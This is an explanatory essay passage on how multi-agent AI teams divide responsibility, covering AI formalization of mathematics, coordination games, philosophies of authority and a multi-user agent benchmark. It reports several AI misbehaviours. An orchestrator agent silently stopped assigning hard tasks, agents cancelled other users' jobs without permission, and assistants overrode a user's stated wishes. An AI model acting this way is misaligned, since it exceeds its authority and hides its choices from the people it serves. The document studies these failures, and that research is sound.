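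A harder definition, of an operation called the Bender-Knuth involution, caused more trouble. The project had two versions of it, each wrong in a different way. Agents assigned to prove theorems about these versions proved whatever was true of them. When a theorem was false, the agents left comments, reported the problem and even supplied counterexamples, but none of them investigated the problem as a whole and worked out how to fix the definitions.

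Gloeckle and colleagues found that under strict rules, which required agents to document exactly what was blocking them and what should happen next, agents became "LLM bureaucrats" who explained why some distant problem prevented them from working. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, the term psychologists use for bystanders' inaction. Agents under looser rules showed more initiative but also produced more duplicated code and clashing conventions. They recommend allowing more freedom at the beginning and tightening the rules as the project nears completion.

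The system also wasted effort by starting tasks too early. In 4,668 cases, an agent stopped because something else had to be done first, and the system put the task back in the queue. The agents knew which tasks depended on which, and often wrote this down without being asked, but the software that assigned tasks didn't use their notes.

A successor called AutoformBot fixes this with a dependency graph, a map of which results rely on which others. Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, describe how it works:

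1. A long-running agent called the orchestrator reads the book and makes a task for each definition and theorem.
2. It links the tasks, so that a theorem waits until the definitions it uses are ready.
3. A dispatcher assigns each ready task to a worker.
4. Reviewers check the result, and the system merges it if it passes.
5. Other agents study the failures and test the finished results, and the orchestrator revises the graph.

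Using mainly Claude Opus 4.6, AutoformBot formalized 2,855 of 4,007 statements in 26 textbooks, or 71%.

AutoformBot can assign one task to several workers and keep the first result that passes. In a test on one textbook, teams with three or five workers on each task had completed about 62–68% of the targets after four hours, compared with 44% for teams with one. Each worker has its own copy of the files, so an unneeded worker uses computing time but, unlike an unneeded rescuer in the water, cannot interfere with the successful attempt.

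Rammal and colleagues also removed the orchestrator's ability to revise the plan, so the team kept its initial graph. This team made faster progress for a while, but with equal budgets it completed 64% of the targets, against 77% for the team whose plan could be revised. The book had only 39 targets, so the difference is about five. The result modestly supports revising the division of work as a project proceeds, but both teams had assigned tasks, so it provides no evidence about self-organization.

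A permanent planner can also deteriorate over long runs. The orchestrator began to write vague, oversized tasks and sometimes stopped assigning difficult ones without telling anybody. Giving some of its work to fresh agents reduced the problem.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected formalizing the proof to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that dozens of Claude agents had written a formal version in 11 days.

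The first few attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, the Columbia University lab whose members built the platform that the agents later used. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof.

The project succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to that platform, Prove2Me. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain that it separates the statement of a theorem from its proof:

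1. An agent posts a statement, which nobody can edit afterwards.
2. The same agent or another one either proves it outright or shows that it follows from several smaller statements, which may still lack proofs.
3. Each smaller statement becomes a task of its own. An agent can prove it without opening the files that rely on it.
4. When the last of the smaller statements has a proof, the platform marks the larger one as proved.

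An agent can check the graph at any time for unproved statements that are ready to work on, so it does not have to remember the whole project or ask its teammates. Agents working on different theorems cannot overwrite each other's work because each proof has its own file. The statements are also fixed, so an agent can rely on a result before anyone has proved it.

Platforms like this also need to prevent agents from stating the same lemma in incompatible forms. Prove2Me lets whoever sets up a project choose milestones, each with a single official statement that everyone uses. The agents need to share only the statement and can prove it however they like.

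Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes agents dividing work among themselves. They kept a shared plan with estimates of how long each part would take. One agent estimated that a step would take weeks and handed it to another, which finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes. Agents usually checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. On the last morning, one reviewer passed a false lemma, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone built on it. Anthropic mentions no lead agent, although the researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told the team which parts to prioritize.

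Separating the agents' work prevented clashes but encouraged duplication. By Claude's own later estimate, about two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word, and more than 300 files contain the same basic lemma. This is a poor way to write a mathematical library, but the team wanted a finished proof quickly, and writing a lemma again was presumably less work than agreeing on where to keep it.

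Two months after the first proof appeared, a much larger team proved the theorem again. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The agents did not have Prove2Me, and no researcher directed them. One agent, the lead, was told to split the problem into parts and assign them. The other 999 were helpers, told to expect work from the lead and ask it about anything unclear.

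The agents also shared a database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. It could handle simultaneous entries from all 1,000 of them. The lead had to decide what the tasks were, and the claims helped settle which agent did each one.

Some interference came from the hardware. When about 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine solved this, and better assignments or better knowledge would not have been an adequate substitute.

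| | First textbook | AutoformBot | First Fermat proof | Second Fermat proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Research model similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early Claude Fable 5.2 |
| **Agents** | About 30,000, short-lived | Thousands | Dozens | 1,000 |
| **Who divided the work** | Software, with a shared list of problems | An orchestrator agent | The agents, using a shared graph | A lead agent, with a database for claims |
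| **Time** | One week | About a week per book | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| **Result** | All 340 targets | 71% of statements in 26 books | Complete proof | Complete proof |

### Failures that better knowledge would remove

These agents were all far from fully informed, and much of what went wrong came from ignorance. Fully informed agents would have kept track of the whole project, recognized the faulty Bender-Knuth definitions immediately, and not mistaken two hours' work for several weeks'. The 4,668 agents that stopped because something else had to be done first would have known not to start.

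Anthropic's peer experiments include a direct measurement of what scattered information costs. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all had favored the worse option, while facts that only one agent had showed that the other was better. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so only 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, found a similar advantage for a single agent when the alternative was a separate agent for each user.)

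Some of the failures would have happened even if the agents had known more. The three Gemini agents knew that the first subtask was free, and each could have done it. Even if they had known everything about formatting numbers, none would have had a reason to leave the subtask to a particular one of the others.

The three definitions of a partition are a less obvious example. An agent that knew a teammate had already written one could have used it. But if all three agents had begun at the same moment, before any definition existed, they could not have used mathematical knowledge to choose one, because the definitions were equivalent. Like drivers choosing a side of the road, they needed to make the same choice. A milestone with an official statement solves this problem by giving every agent the same definition.

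Both problems are easy to solve in software. If 1,000 identical agents opened a list of 60 statements and all started at the top, 999 of them would be redundant, but a record that lets only one agent claim each task would spread them out almost at once. Most of the harm in these projects seems to have come from limited knowledge and attention, and only a small part from ties of the kind Ann and Ben face. The experiments are therefore good evidence that current agents benefit from assigned responsibility, but weaker evidence that fully informed agents would.

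### Whether newer models need less structure

Developers have often built the division of labor into the software by hardcoding a role for each agent. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* notes that this is common in systems built on Claude 4. One might expect better models to need less such hardcoding.

The second Fermat proof seems to support that expectation. An earlier model had failed without Prove2Me, while a newer one succeeded with ordinary tools and two roles. But the second team had a considerable head start, with part of the planning already done. Anthropic gave it 47 lemmas that the first team had proved, the necessary definitions, and a list of the theorem and 59 steps toward it. The first team had started with only the theorem.

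The second team finished about nine times faster than the first, but it probably had more than ten times as many agents. The reduction in tokens is better evidence of efficiency than the speedup, though the supplied lemmas and the newer model may explain much of it.

There are some signs that newer models divide responsibilities among themselves when nobody outside the team specifies a division. The agents building the fantasy game kept to their own files, the ones looking for security flaws specialized, and the first Fermat team kept a common plan and passed tasks around. Sonnet 5 may rely less on divided responsibilities, since its agents could work in the same files without the conflicts that made earlier models fail. File ownership matters less if agents can reliably merge their changes with their teammates' changes.

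Measuring how much a lead contributes would require running the same model on the same problem with the same database, once with a lead and once without. The two Fermat runs do not allow this comparison because the model, the tools and the starting material all changed between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty with their own projects. In one, six agents using Prove2Me produced 151,000 lines in 13 days, somewhat more than the 30,000 agents on the first textbook had written, but the six used newer models and worked on a different book.

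In tests of AutoformBot that changed only the model, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of one textbook's targets within a fixed budget, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%. Rammal and colleagues also tried removing parts of the system, and no removal made as large a difference.

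## Who decides when informed agents disagree about what would help

The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem shared a goal, as did the onlookers on Goodin's beach, but agents can know all the same facts and still want different things.

Suppose Ann and Ben are doctors looking after an unconscious patient who left no instructions. The patient needs two doses of a drug tonight, and each doctor orders one dose. Drug A would let him live a little longer, drug B would leave him in less pain, and mixing the two is dangerous. Ann and Ben agree on the size of both benefits, but Ann cares more about the extra time and Ben cares more about the pain.

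| | Ben gives A | Ben gives B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives A** | Ann 10, Ben 7 | Ann 0, Ben 0 |
| **Ann gives B** | Ann 0, Ben 0 | Ann 7, Ben 10 |

There are two equilibria, as there were on the beach, and both doctors prefer either one to a mixture. But Ann prefers one and Ben prefers the other. If each insists on the drug he or she thinks is better, they both get 0.

Leaving the choice to chance does not help much. In the only equilibrium that treats them alike, each orders his or her favorite with probability 10/17, or about 59%. They then order the same drug only 48% of the time, and each has an expected payoff of about 4.1, less than the 7 either would get by agreeing to the other's favorite.

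### When talking does not end the dispute

On the beach, Ann's shout of "I'll go" worked because Ben did not mind which of them went. If she now says "I'm ordering A", he can reply "I'm ordering B". Neither has misled the other or overlooked a fact, and each may fully understand the other's reasons.

Ann might do better by placing her order before they talk. If she can't cancel it and Ben knows this, he has to choose between 7 and 0, so he will order A too. Ordering first is worth 3 to each of them, so both have a reason to act early. If each orders before learning what the other has ordered, the patient gets the mixture.

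A rule about who decides avoids this. Suppose the hospital's rule is that the doctor who admitted the patient chooses the drug, and Ann admitted the patient. Ben expects her to order A, so he orders A and gets 7. Nobody has to punish him for disobeying, because following the rule is his best choice once he expects her to follow it. If he thinks the rule is unfair, they can toss a coin for the right to choose, which gives each of them an expected payoff of 8.5.

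Such a rule gives Ann jurisdiction, a recognized right to decide a matter even when others would decide it differently. Ben then has to help with a treatment he thinks is second best, which is more than the bathers had to do once the lifeguard was appointed. They only had to keep clear of a rescue they all wanted.

The leads of the UN's relief clusters have responsibility but little jurisdiction. They can ask other organizations to fill a gap but cannot overrule them. A power to overrule would be most useful when two organizations' work would clash and delay would lead to deaths. The lead would not need better judgment than the others. But the power would let one agency's priorities prevail over everyone else's, which is a good reason to limit it to clashes.

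The hospital's rule works without enforcement only because both doctors would rather agree than clash. If Ben valued drug A at −5, he would do better by ordering B even when he knew Ann had ordered A.

### Whether morally perfect people would need a government

James Madison wrote that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, argues that he was wrong. Kavka's argument runs roughly as follows:

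1. Morally perfect people can still disagree, for instance about the scope of a moral principle or how it applies to a case.
2. Most of them may be willing to compromise, but some will care more about a particular principle than about reaching a settlement. Kavka calls them "uncompromisers".
3. When an uncompromiser meets a compromiser, the uncompromiser wins. Other people notice that this works, and more of them stop compromising.
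4. Eventually uncompromisers mostly meet each other, and their disputes go on without end.
5. A government that can enforce settlements ends the disputes. It also assures each side that the other will keep to the terms.

In the two-drug case, an uncompromiser is someone who values the other side's treatment at less than 0. Kavka considers the objection that such people would set up voluntary arbitration and promise to accept the result. He replies that those who rank other values above keeping promises will either refuse to promise or break their word when something more important is at stake. If someone forces them to comply, the arbitrator is in effect a government.

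Brennan and Freiman (2022), in *Why not anarchism?*, argue that a society of fully just people would not need a state. They doubt that morally perfect people would trample on others to get their way, and argue that any who did would be the most eager to take control of the government. They think good people could settle their differences by paying each other or by going to arbitration, as baseball players and their teams do over salaries.

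However, they accept that a good society would have rules and institutions for coordinating people. They object to a state that claims a monopoly on force. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether good people would have to be forced to accept a decision. They largely agree that good people would need somebody to make it, and only this point bears on whether Ann and Ben need a rule.

Kavka's angels are morally perfect but fallible. Brennan and Freiman point out that people who always got morality right might never have a moral conflict. If there is a correct way to weigh time against pain, and unlimited knowledge includes it, Ann and Ben would both know which drug is better. They would have no dispute if both wanted to do what was right.

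This objection limits the example but does not defeat it. There may be no single correct way to weigh a week of life against a week of pain. Agents can also properly have different aims because they act for different principals. Two divorce lawyers could know every fact about the marriage and every moral truth, and one would still represent the wife and the other the husband.

### Kant on following one's own judgment

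Immanuel Kant argued for public authority without assuming that people are selfish. *Disagreement, Unilateral Judgment, and Kant’s Argument for Rule by Law* (Koltonski, 2021) quotes the central passage of his argument. Kant writes that however "good and right-loving" people are, they cannot be secure from each other while each has a right to act on their own judgment of what is right. They must therefore leave this condition, which he calls the state of nature, and live under common laws.

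Suppose Ann and Ben own neighboring fields and sincerely disagree about where the boundary is. Ripstein (2009), in *Force and Freedom*, reads Kant as holding that, without an institution to settle the matter, neither has to defer to the other's judgment. If Ann builds a fence where she thinks the line runs, she treats her judgment as binding on Ben but denies that his is binding on her. For Kant, this is incompatible with their equality, even if she is right about the line.

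The philosopher David Enoch objects to this kind of argument. Ann's reason for building the fence there is that the line is there, not that she believes it is. She might be mistaken, but she is not claiming special authority for her own opinions.

Koltonski replies by comparing the case with games. Baseball players may choose their own moves, but the game would break down if each could also decide which moves were legal. If a runner judges himself safe and the fielder judges him out, a runner who stays on base is in effect acting as umpire for both teams, even if his only reason for staying is that he really was safe.

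This answer is good for ordinary players but weaker for fully informed agents. Koltonski allows that the rules may give a definite answer that the players cannot discover. Players with unlimited knowledge would know whether the ball had reached the base first, so they would seldom need an umpire to decide that.

Ripstein's own explanation suits fully informed agents better. He argues that the concepts and the facts together may not guarantee agreement about a particular case. Koltonski takes an example from Thomas Sinclair, in which the law gives you the clamshells in the sea and me the ones on the beach, and the waves keep rolling one shell back and forth. We can both see exactly where the shell is, but we can't tell who owns it.

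Koltonski objects that if the boundary between two fields has no right location, it would be a mistake for either owner to form a belief about where it is. He leaves open whether the same objection applies to the shell. In either case, fully informed people would presumably notice that there was no right answer. They would then stop arguing about who was right, but would still have to decide who gets the shell or the strip of land.

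*Kant's positivism* (Waldron 1999) also bases an argument for law on disagreement. Its example is whether parents may cut a child out of their will. People can keep disagreeing about this, as they do about modern novels or the causes of the Punic Wars, but they also agree that the community must have one position on what property owners may do. Similarly, Ann and Ben can keep their different views about pain, but they have to order the same drug tonight. Baxley also concludes, against Robert Hanna's reading of Kant as an anarchist, that even "Kantian angels" would need a state.

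### Authority as a way of choosing

John Finnis is one of several legal philosophers who connect authority with coordination more directly. In *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), he holds that a group can choose a common course of action only by unanimity or by authority. He adds that a group of clever and dedicated people may need more authority than other groups, since its members keep thinking of new projects and better ways to carry them out. Similarly, Ann and Ben could disagree about which drug to use only because they knew of more than one.

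In *Government Is Not a Necessary Evil*, the political scientist James Rogers reaches a similar conclusion about people without sin, partly because they would not know everything. But his example, choosing which side of the road to drive on, would be a problem even for drivers who did know everything.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that, in the usual case, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by judging for themselves. Many of the grounds he lists depend on human limits. The authority may know more, be less biased, or save people the effort of deciding. Fully informed agents would have little use for these. But Raz also mentions that an authority whose legitimacy people recognize can achieve things that no individual can. A chief physician whom both doctors obey can ensure that the patient gets two doses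 of the same drug, which Ben cannot do by himself.

According to Raz, an authority's decision should replace the reasons behind it instead of being added to them. Suppose the chief physician weighs the extra time against the pain and chooses A. If Ann and Ben each weigh them again and count the chief's decision as one more consideration, they could reach different answers and order different drugs. Ben may still think the chief was wrong, but he should not act on that view tonight.

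Scott Shapiro, in *Legality* (2011), extends Bratman's theory of plans to whole legal systems. On his view, law exists to make plans for communities whose moral problems have solutions that are complex, contentious or arbitrary. Unlimited knowledge might resolve the complexity, but it would not settle an arbitrary choice, such as which onlooker should swim, and it might not settle a contentious one, such as how to weigh time against pain.

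Shapiro also points out that a plan is useless if people can apply it only by answering the question it was supposed to settle. "The doctor with the better treatment decides" is a bad rule for this reason, because Ann and Ben would each apply it in their own favor. "The doctor who admitted the patient decides" is workable because they can look up who admitted him without first agreeing about the drugs.

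### Bargains and votes

Perhaps agents need authority only when they cannot bargain or vote. Ann could let Ben choose tonight's drug if he lets her choose for the next patient. If the values are the same in the next case, each doctor will get a total of 17 from the two patients, and no one will need the power to overrule anyone. Full knowledge makes such deals easier because each doctor knows what the other would accept.

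But there are usually several deals that both would accept, and they will disagree about which is best. Ann may want to choose first, or to make two choices out of three. The agent who can wait longer has an advantage, but the patient suffers from the delay. For a deal to work, Ann and Ben must also expect to work together again or have something else to trade.

Voting doesn't help two people who disagree, since the result is always a tie. A third doctor, Cara, can break it. If there is also a third drug, C, however, the vote may have no stable winner:

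| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | A | B | C |
| **Ben** | B | C | A |
| **Cara** | C | A | B |

A majority of the agents prefers drug A to drug B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. If they vote first on A against B and then put the winner against C, they will choose C. If they start with B against C and then put the winner against A, they will choose A. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the drug, even though everyone votes honestly and knows everything about all three drugs.

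A vote binds the people who lose it, so in Finnis's terms it is a form of authority. Bargaining is a more genuine alternative to authority because it ends in unanimity. Agents with plenty of time and something to trade can bargain instead of relying on a permanent decision-maker, but they still need to know what happens if they haven't reached a deal when the patient needs his dose.

### When any one agent can act for everybody

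In the two-drug case, a treatment succeeds only if both doctors give it, so either can make it fail. A different problem arises when any one agent can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a group of well-meaning agents will then act too often.

One example is the Australian landowner Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two European rabbits in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits but did not.

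In their model, several agents can each take a step whose true value, *V*, is the same whoever takes it. Each agent estimates *V* with a random error, independently of the others, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the chance that a single agent wrongly goes ahead is *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Suppose the step is giving a patient an experimental drug that would do more harm than good (*V* = −1), and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent will then overestimate the drug's value enough to give it about 16% of the time.

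| Agents who can give the drug | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Although none of the agents is reckless or biased, the patient's treatment depends on whichever of them makes the most optimistic mistake, and that mistake is likely to be bigger in a larger group.

Unlimited knowledge would remove this problem, because every agent would know that *V* is −1 and nobody would give the drug. But knowledge would not help if the agents disagreed about values. Suppose that the drug gives the patient another month of life in severe pain, that all the agents know this, and that 16% of agents in general think such a month is worthwhile. If a hospital picks five agents at random, the chance that at least one of them will want to give the drug is again 58%, and more research would not reduce it.

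If errors are the problem, the agents can pool their information, or each can be more cautious. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask what the step is worth assuming everyone else has judged it a bad idea. In one version of their model, an agent acting with three others should go ahead only if its estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. Neither remedy does much about a difference in values. An agent that thinks a painful month is worth having has no reason to change its mind when it learns that others don't.

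Letting one agent decide, or holding a vote, works in both cases. If only one of the five may decide, the chance that the patient gets the drug falls from 58% to 16%. If they decide by majority, it falls to about 3%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of letting the tallest agent decide, and describe the required attitude as "comply in action, defy in thought".

The choice of who decides matters more when the agents disagree about values. If they differ only because of random errors, one is as good a judge as another, and choosing the tallest is harmless. If they differ in values, the tallest agent gets to impose its values on the patient. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a vote should include everyone the decision affects, not just those able to carry it out. In the hospital, that would include patients and their families.

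Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that stopping people from acting alone also has drawbacks. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't, so majority rule among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes like this may be easier to remember than failures, but they don't claim that acting alone is always wrong.

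### The price of jurisdiction

Giving each agent its own area to decide can lead to results that all of them dislike. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that this is unavoidable in general. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* retells, is about two men called Lewd and Prude and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. There are three possible outcomes:

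| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lewd's ranking** | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| **Prude's ranking** | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy the book but would most like to see Prude have to read it. Prude would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Suppose each man has jurisdiction over whether he himself reads the book. Then:

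1. Lewd decides between reading it and nobody reading it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
2. Prude decides between reading it and nobody reading it, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so it should rank higher.

The three rankings form a cycle. If the men use their rights, Lewd reads the book, which both think is worse than Prude reading it.

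In this example the two men's choices have one outcome in common ("nobody reads it"), but a circle can also arise when they have none in common. Suppose Ann decides between *w* and *x*, and Ben between *y* and *z*. Ann's ranking, from best to worst, is *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, and Ben's is *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*. Ann's right puts *w* above *x*, and Ben's puts *y* above *z*. Both prefer *x* to *y* and *z* to *w*, so the combined ranking is again a circle. If the two agents had rights over the same pair, those rights would conflict whenever the agents disagreed about it. These are the only possible cases, so no method of ranking outcomes can handle all possible preferences, avoid circles, respect unanimous preferences and give at least two agents a choice of their own.

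The proof does not assume ignorance, so it applies to better-informed agents too. A common reply is that Lewd and Prude are meddlesome, and that the problem goes away if people care only about their own reading. This may be reasonable for books, but it helps less with altruists who disagree about values. They are extremely meddlesome in this sense, because they care about everyone's welfare and have views on every decision that affects it.

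The agents can sometimes avoid this problem by making a trade. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer that outcome. Jurisdiction therefore does less harm if agents may give it up by agreement, though they need time to make the deal and reason to trust each other to keep it.

Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, suggest another way out, which is to let an agent decide a matter only if its choice does not impose "strong negative externalities", meaning serious harm to others who have no say. This is also a sensible test of where one agent's jurisdiction should stop.

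### Drawing boundaries between AI agents

A hospital that used several AI agents could divide decisions among them in at least three ways:

| Boundary | Example | A dispute at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| **By person served** | Each patient has an agent that decides on that patient's care | Two patients need the only scanner |
| **By resource** | One agent books the scanner and another books the operating rooms | A patient needs both within the same hour |
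| **By type of decision** | One agent decides which drugs are safe and another decides who can go home | A patient could go home only with a risky drug |

Dividing decisions by patient gives each patient an advocate, and it works well when one patient's care has little effect on another's. Under Saari and Petron's test, a patient's agent could choose between two painkillers but could not reserve the scanner all day. Paliskara and colleagues found that this division also loses some of the benefits of joint planning.

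Putting one agent in charge of each resource prevents two agents from booking a hospital's scanner for the same time. But the agent in charge of the scanner has to decide whose need is greater, so its values affect every patient who needs a scan. Hospital managers might therefore want to set the order of priority themselves and leave the agent to apply it.

Dividing authority by type of decision is most useful when one kind of mistake is especially serious, as missing a case of sepsis was in the experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues. But an agent in charge of safety can block too many treatments, particularly if it is held responsible for harm from drugs but not for harm from leaving patients untreated.

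The two-drug case also suggests that decisions that strongly affect each other should be assigned to the same agent. Making one doctor responsible for the patient would have ended the dispute, but putting Ann in charge of drug A and Ben in charge of drug B would have made things worse. Each could then have ordered a dose within their authority, and the patient would have received both drugs.

Agents outside a boundary have weaker duties toward it than agents inside it. Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy 33* attribute a similar distinction to Waldron's work on the duty to obey the law, in which insiders have to accept a state's rulings about their rights, whereas outsiders only have to avoid undermining them. Agents on a ward would have to carry out the hospital's decisions about the scanner. A research laboratory's agent would not have to help, but it should not alter the bookings.

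No division will cover every case, as UNHCR and the water cluster could find if they shared a broken pump. The agents therefore need a rule for disputes at the edges, and they need it before the first dispute. One possibility is:

1. The drug-safety agent can forbid a treatment but cannot choose the replacement.
2. If two agents claim the same decision, the patient's own agent makes it, unless another patient would lose out.
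3. If another patient would lose out, a named doctor decides within ten minutes.
4. If the doctor does not answer in time, the agents follow a fixed order of priority.
5. Until there is a decision, no agent takes a step that it cannot undo.

The last item stops agents from gaining an advantage by acting first, as Ann could by ordering early. On its own, though, it would let an agent who preferred to do nothing get its way by prolonging the argument. The time limit prevents this. The fixed order should use facts that the agents can check without settling their disagreement, such as which patient arrived first. "The patient who would benefit most" would work for agents who measured benefit the same way, but agents with different values could use it to pick different patients.

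## AI agents serving different people with a shared resource

Some companies already offer software that lets different people's AI agents act on a shared resource, as the patients' agents would in a hospital. For example, the delivery company DoorDash lets several people's agents add food to one group order. Paliskara and colleagues tested whether groups do better with one agent per person or a single agent for everybody. They ran 77 scenarios, of which 74 make up a benchmark called MAMUBench.

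### Four things to share

The researchers simulated the users, mostly with scripted messages, and built four environments:

| Environment | What the users share | What they want | How the researchers scored the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing** | An overnight budget of AI tokens | 4–16 researchers want their jobs finished | Value of the finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan |
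| **Software release** | One or two machines for testing code | Four people each want a repair included before a deadline | Value of the repairs included, compared with the best possible plan |
| **Clinic** | A fully booked calendar | Urgent patients need appointments by their deadlines | Share of them booked in time, with any displaced patient rebooked |
| **Personal assistants** | A food order or a booking | 4–16 people want a meal or a trip, and one has made a particular request | Share of runs in which the final order or booking honors that request |

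The shared resource never covered everything the users wanted, but they usually made it clear where to compromise. In one computing scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, but their jobs need 288 million. Nadia wants 40 tests for an executive review on Monday. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, though the later ones add less than the first few. Omar has routine checks that he is willing to cut, and Rosa has a large job that can wait until Friday. The budget would cover all of Nadia's tests and five of Viktor's experiments, but the jobs start automatically, so somebody has to stop the rest.

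In each environment, the researchers compared a "coordinator", a single agent that received every user's request, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. Team members could message each other, but the researchers also ran silent teams whose members could not.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

The coordinator did better than the team in all four environments. These are the average scores for the two Claude models, the only ones tested in every environment:

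| | Opus 5, one for all | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one for all | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Software release** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| **Personal assistants** | 88% | 44% | 75% | 37% |

Other models showed the same pattern. In the computing environment, the coordinator beat the team in 20 of 25 scenarios with GPT-5.6-sol, 22 with GPT-5.6-terra and 18 with Qwen3.8-max. As personal assistants, the two GPT models also honored the request about twice as often when one agent served everyone, including in scenarios where the request affected somebody's health, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

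A coordinator has two advantages over a team. It sees every request, and it doesn't have to agree with anybody. The clinic results help separate the two advantages. Dennis Ashfold takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and needs a prompt blood test when he starts certain other medicines. In one version, he phones to say that a dentist has just given him one of these medicines. In the other, he asks only to move next week's routine test, and over an hour later his daughter phones about her own inhaler and mentions his new medicine to a different agent.

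| | One call, one for all | One call, one each | Several calls, one for all | Several calls, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 5** | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| **Sonnet 5** | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
| **GPT-5.6-sol** | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| **GPT-5.6-terra** | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| **Qwen3.8-max** | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For Sonnet 5 and the GPT models, most of the team's disadvantage disappeared when each patient gave all the facts in one call. Their main problem was evidently scattered information, which agents with unlimited knowledge would not face. Opus 5's teams did about equally badly either way. In 80% of the cases where they missed a patient whose facts had arrived in several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end of the run. The agents often booked such patients on a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

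Letting agents send messages did not always improve results. In the clinic runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without messages and 69.5% with them. The silent agents could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, where they may have found most of the information they needed. In the computing environment, which had no such notes, silent teams reached only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

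The size of these gaps probably depends on the scenarios, which the researchers wrote with the help of language models and designed to create scarcity. They also screened the clinic scenarios to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well in them, which may have favored coordinators. Real users could object, change their minds or talk to each other, and many groups have enough of whatever they share.

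### Stalling, overriding and making things up

Larger computing teams tended to stall. As they grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, which is only one or two agents in a typical team of sixteen.

Every user had an agent, but Paliskara and colleagues suggest that nobody took responsibility for setting priorities across the whole budget. Because the jobs started automatically, neglecting that task led to a clash in which some jobs used up tokens that others needed. Larger teams' lower scores were associated especially with spending on jobs that never finished.

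Some agents took charge without permission by canceling or cutting back other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. It is therefore not a clear case of clashing interventions, since the group often gained even though the user whose job was canceled lost out.

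Clashes were clearer among the personal assistants. In one scenario, four colleagues share a dinner order with a $92 limit. Darius has celiac disease, but he has left his agent a note asking the group not to spend the budget on a special gluten-free meal. Two plain side dishes are enough for him, and with those the whole order comes to $91.90. An agent that tried to help by ordering him a full meal would go against his wishes and leave less for the others.

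Across all the personal assistant scenarios, 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, included at least one edit that went against the special request and left the person who made that request worse off. One Sonnet 5 run had 519 such edits. Agents sometimes repaired the damage before ordering, but often did not.

Agents also placed many orders too early. In 94–99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed it had been sent the request or had a user who made it. But the agent could see the request when it ordered in only 47–67% of these runs. Messages appeared at the start of the recipient's next turn, so an agent could place the order while a message was still waiting. This is like Ben not hearing Ann over the wind, except that the agent would have received the message if it had waited.

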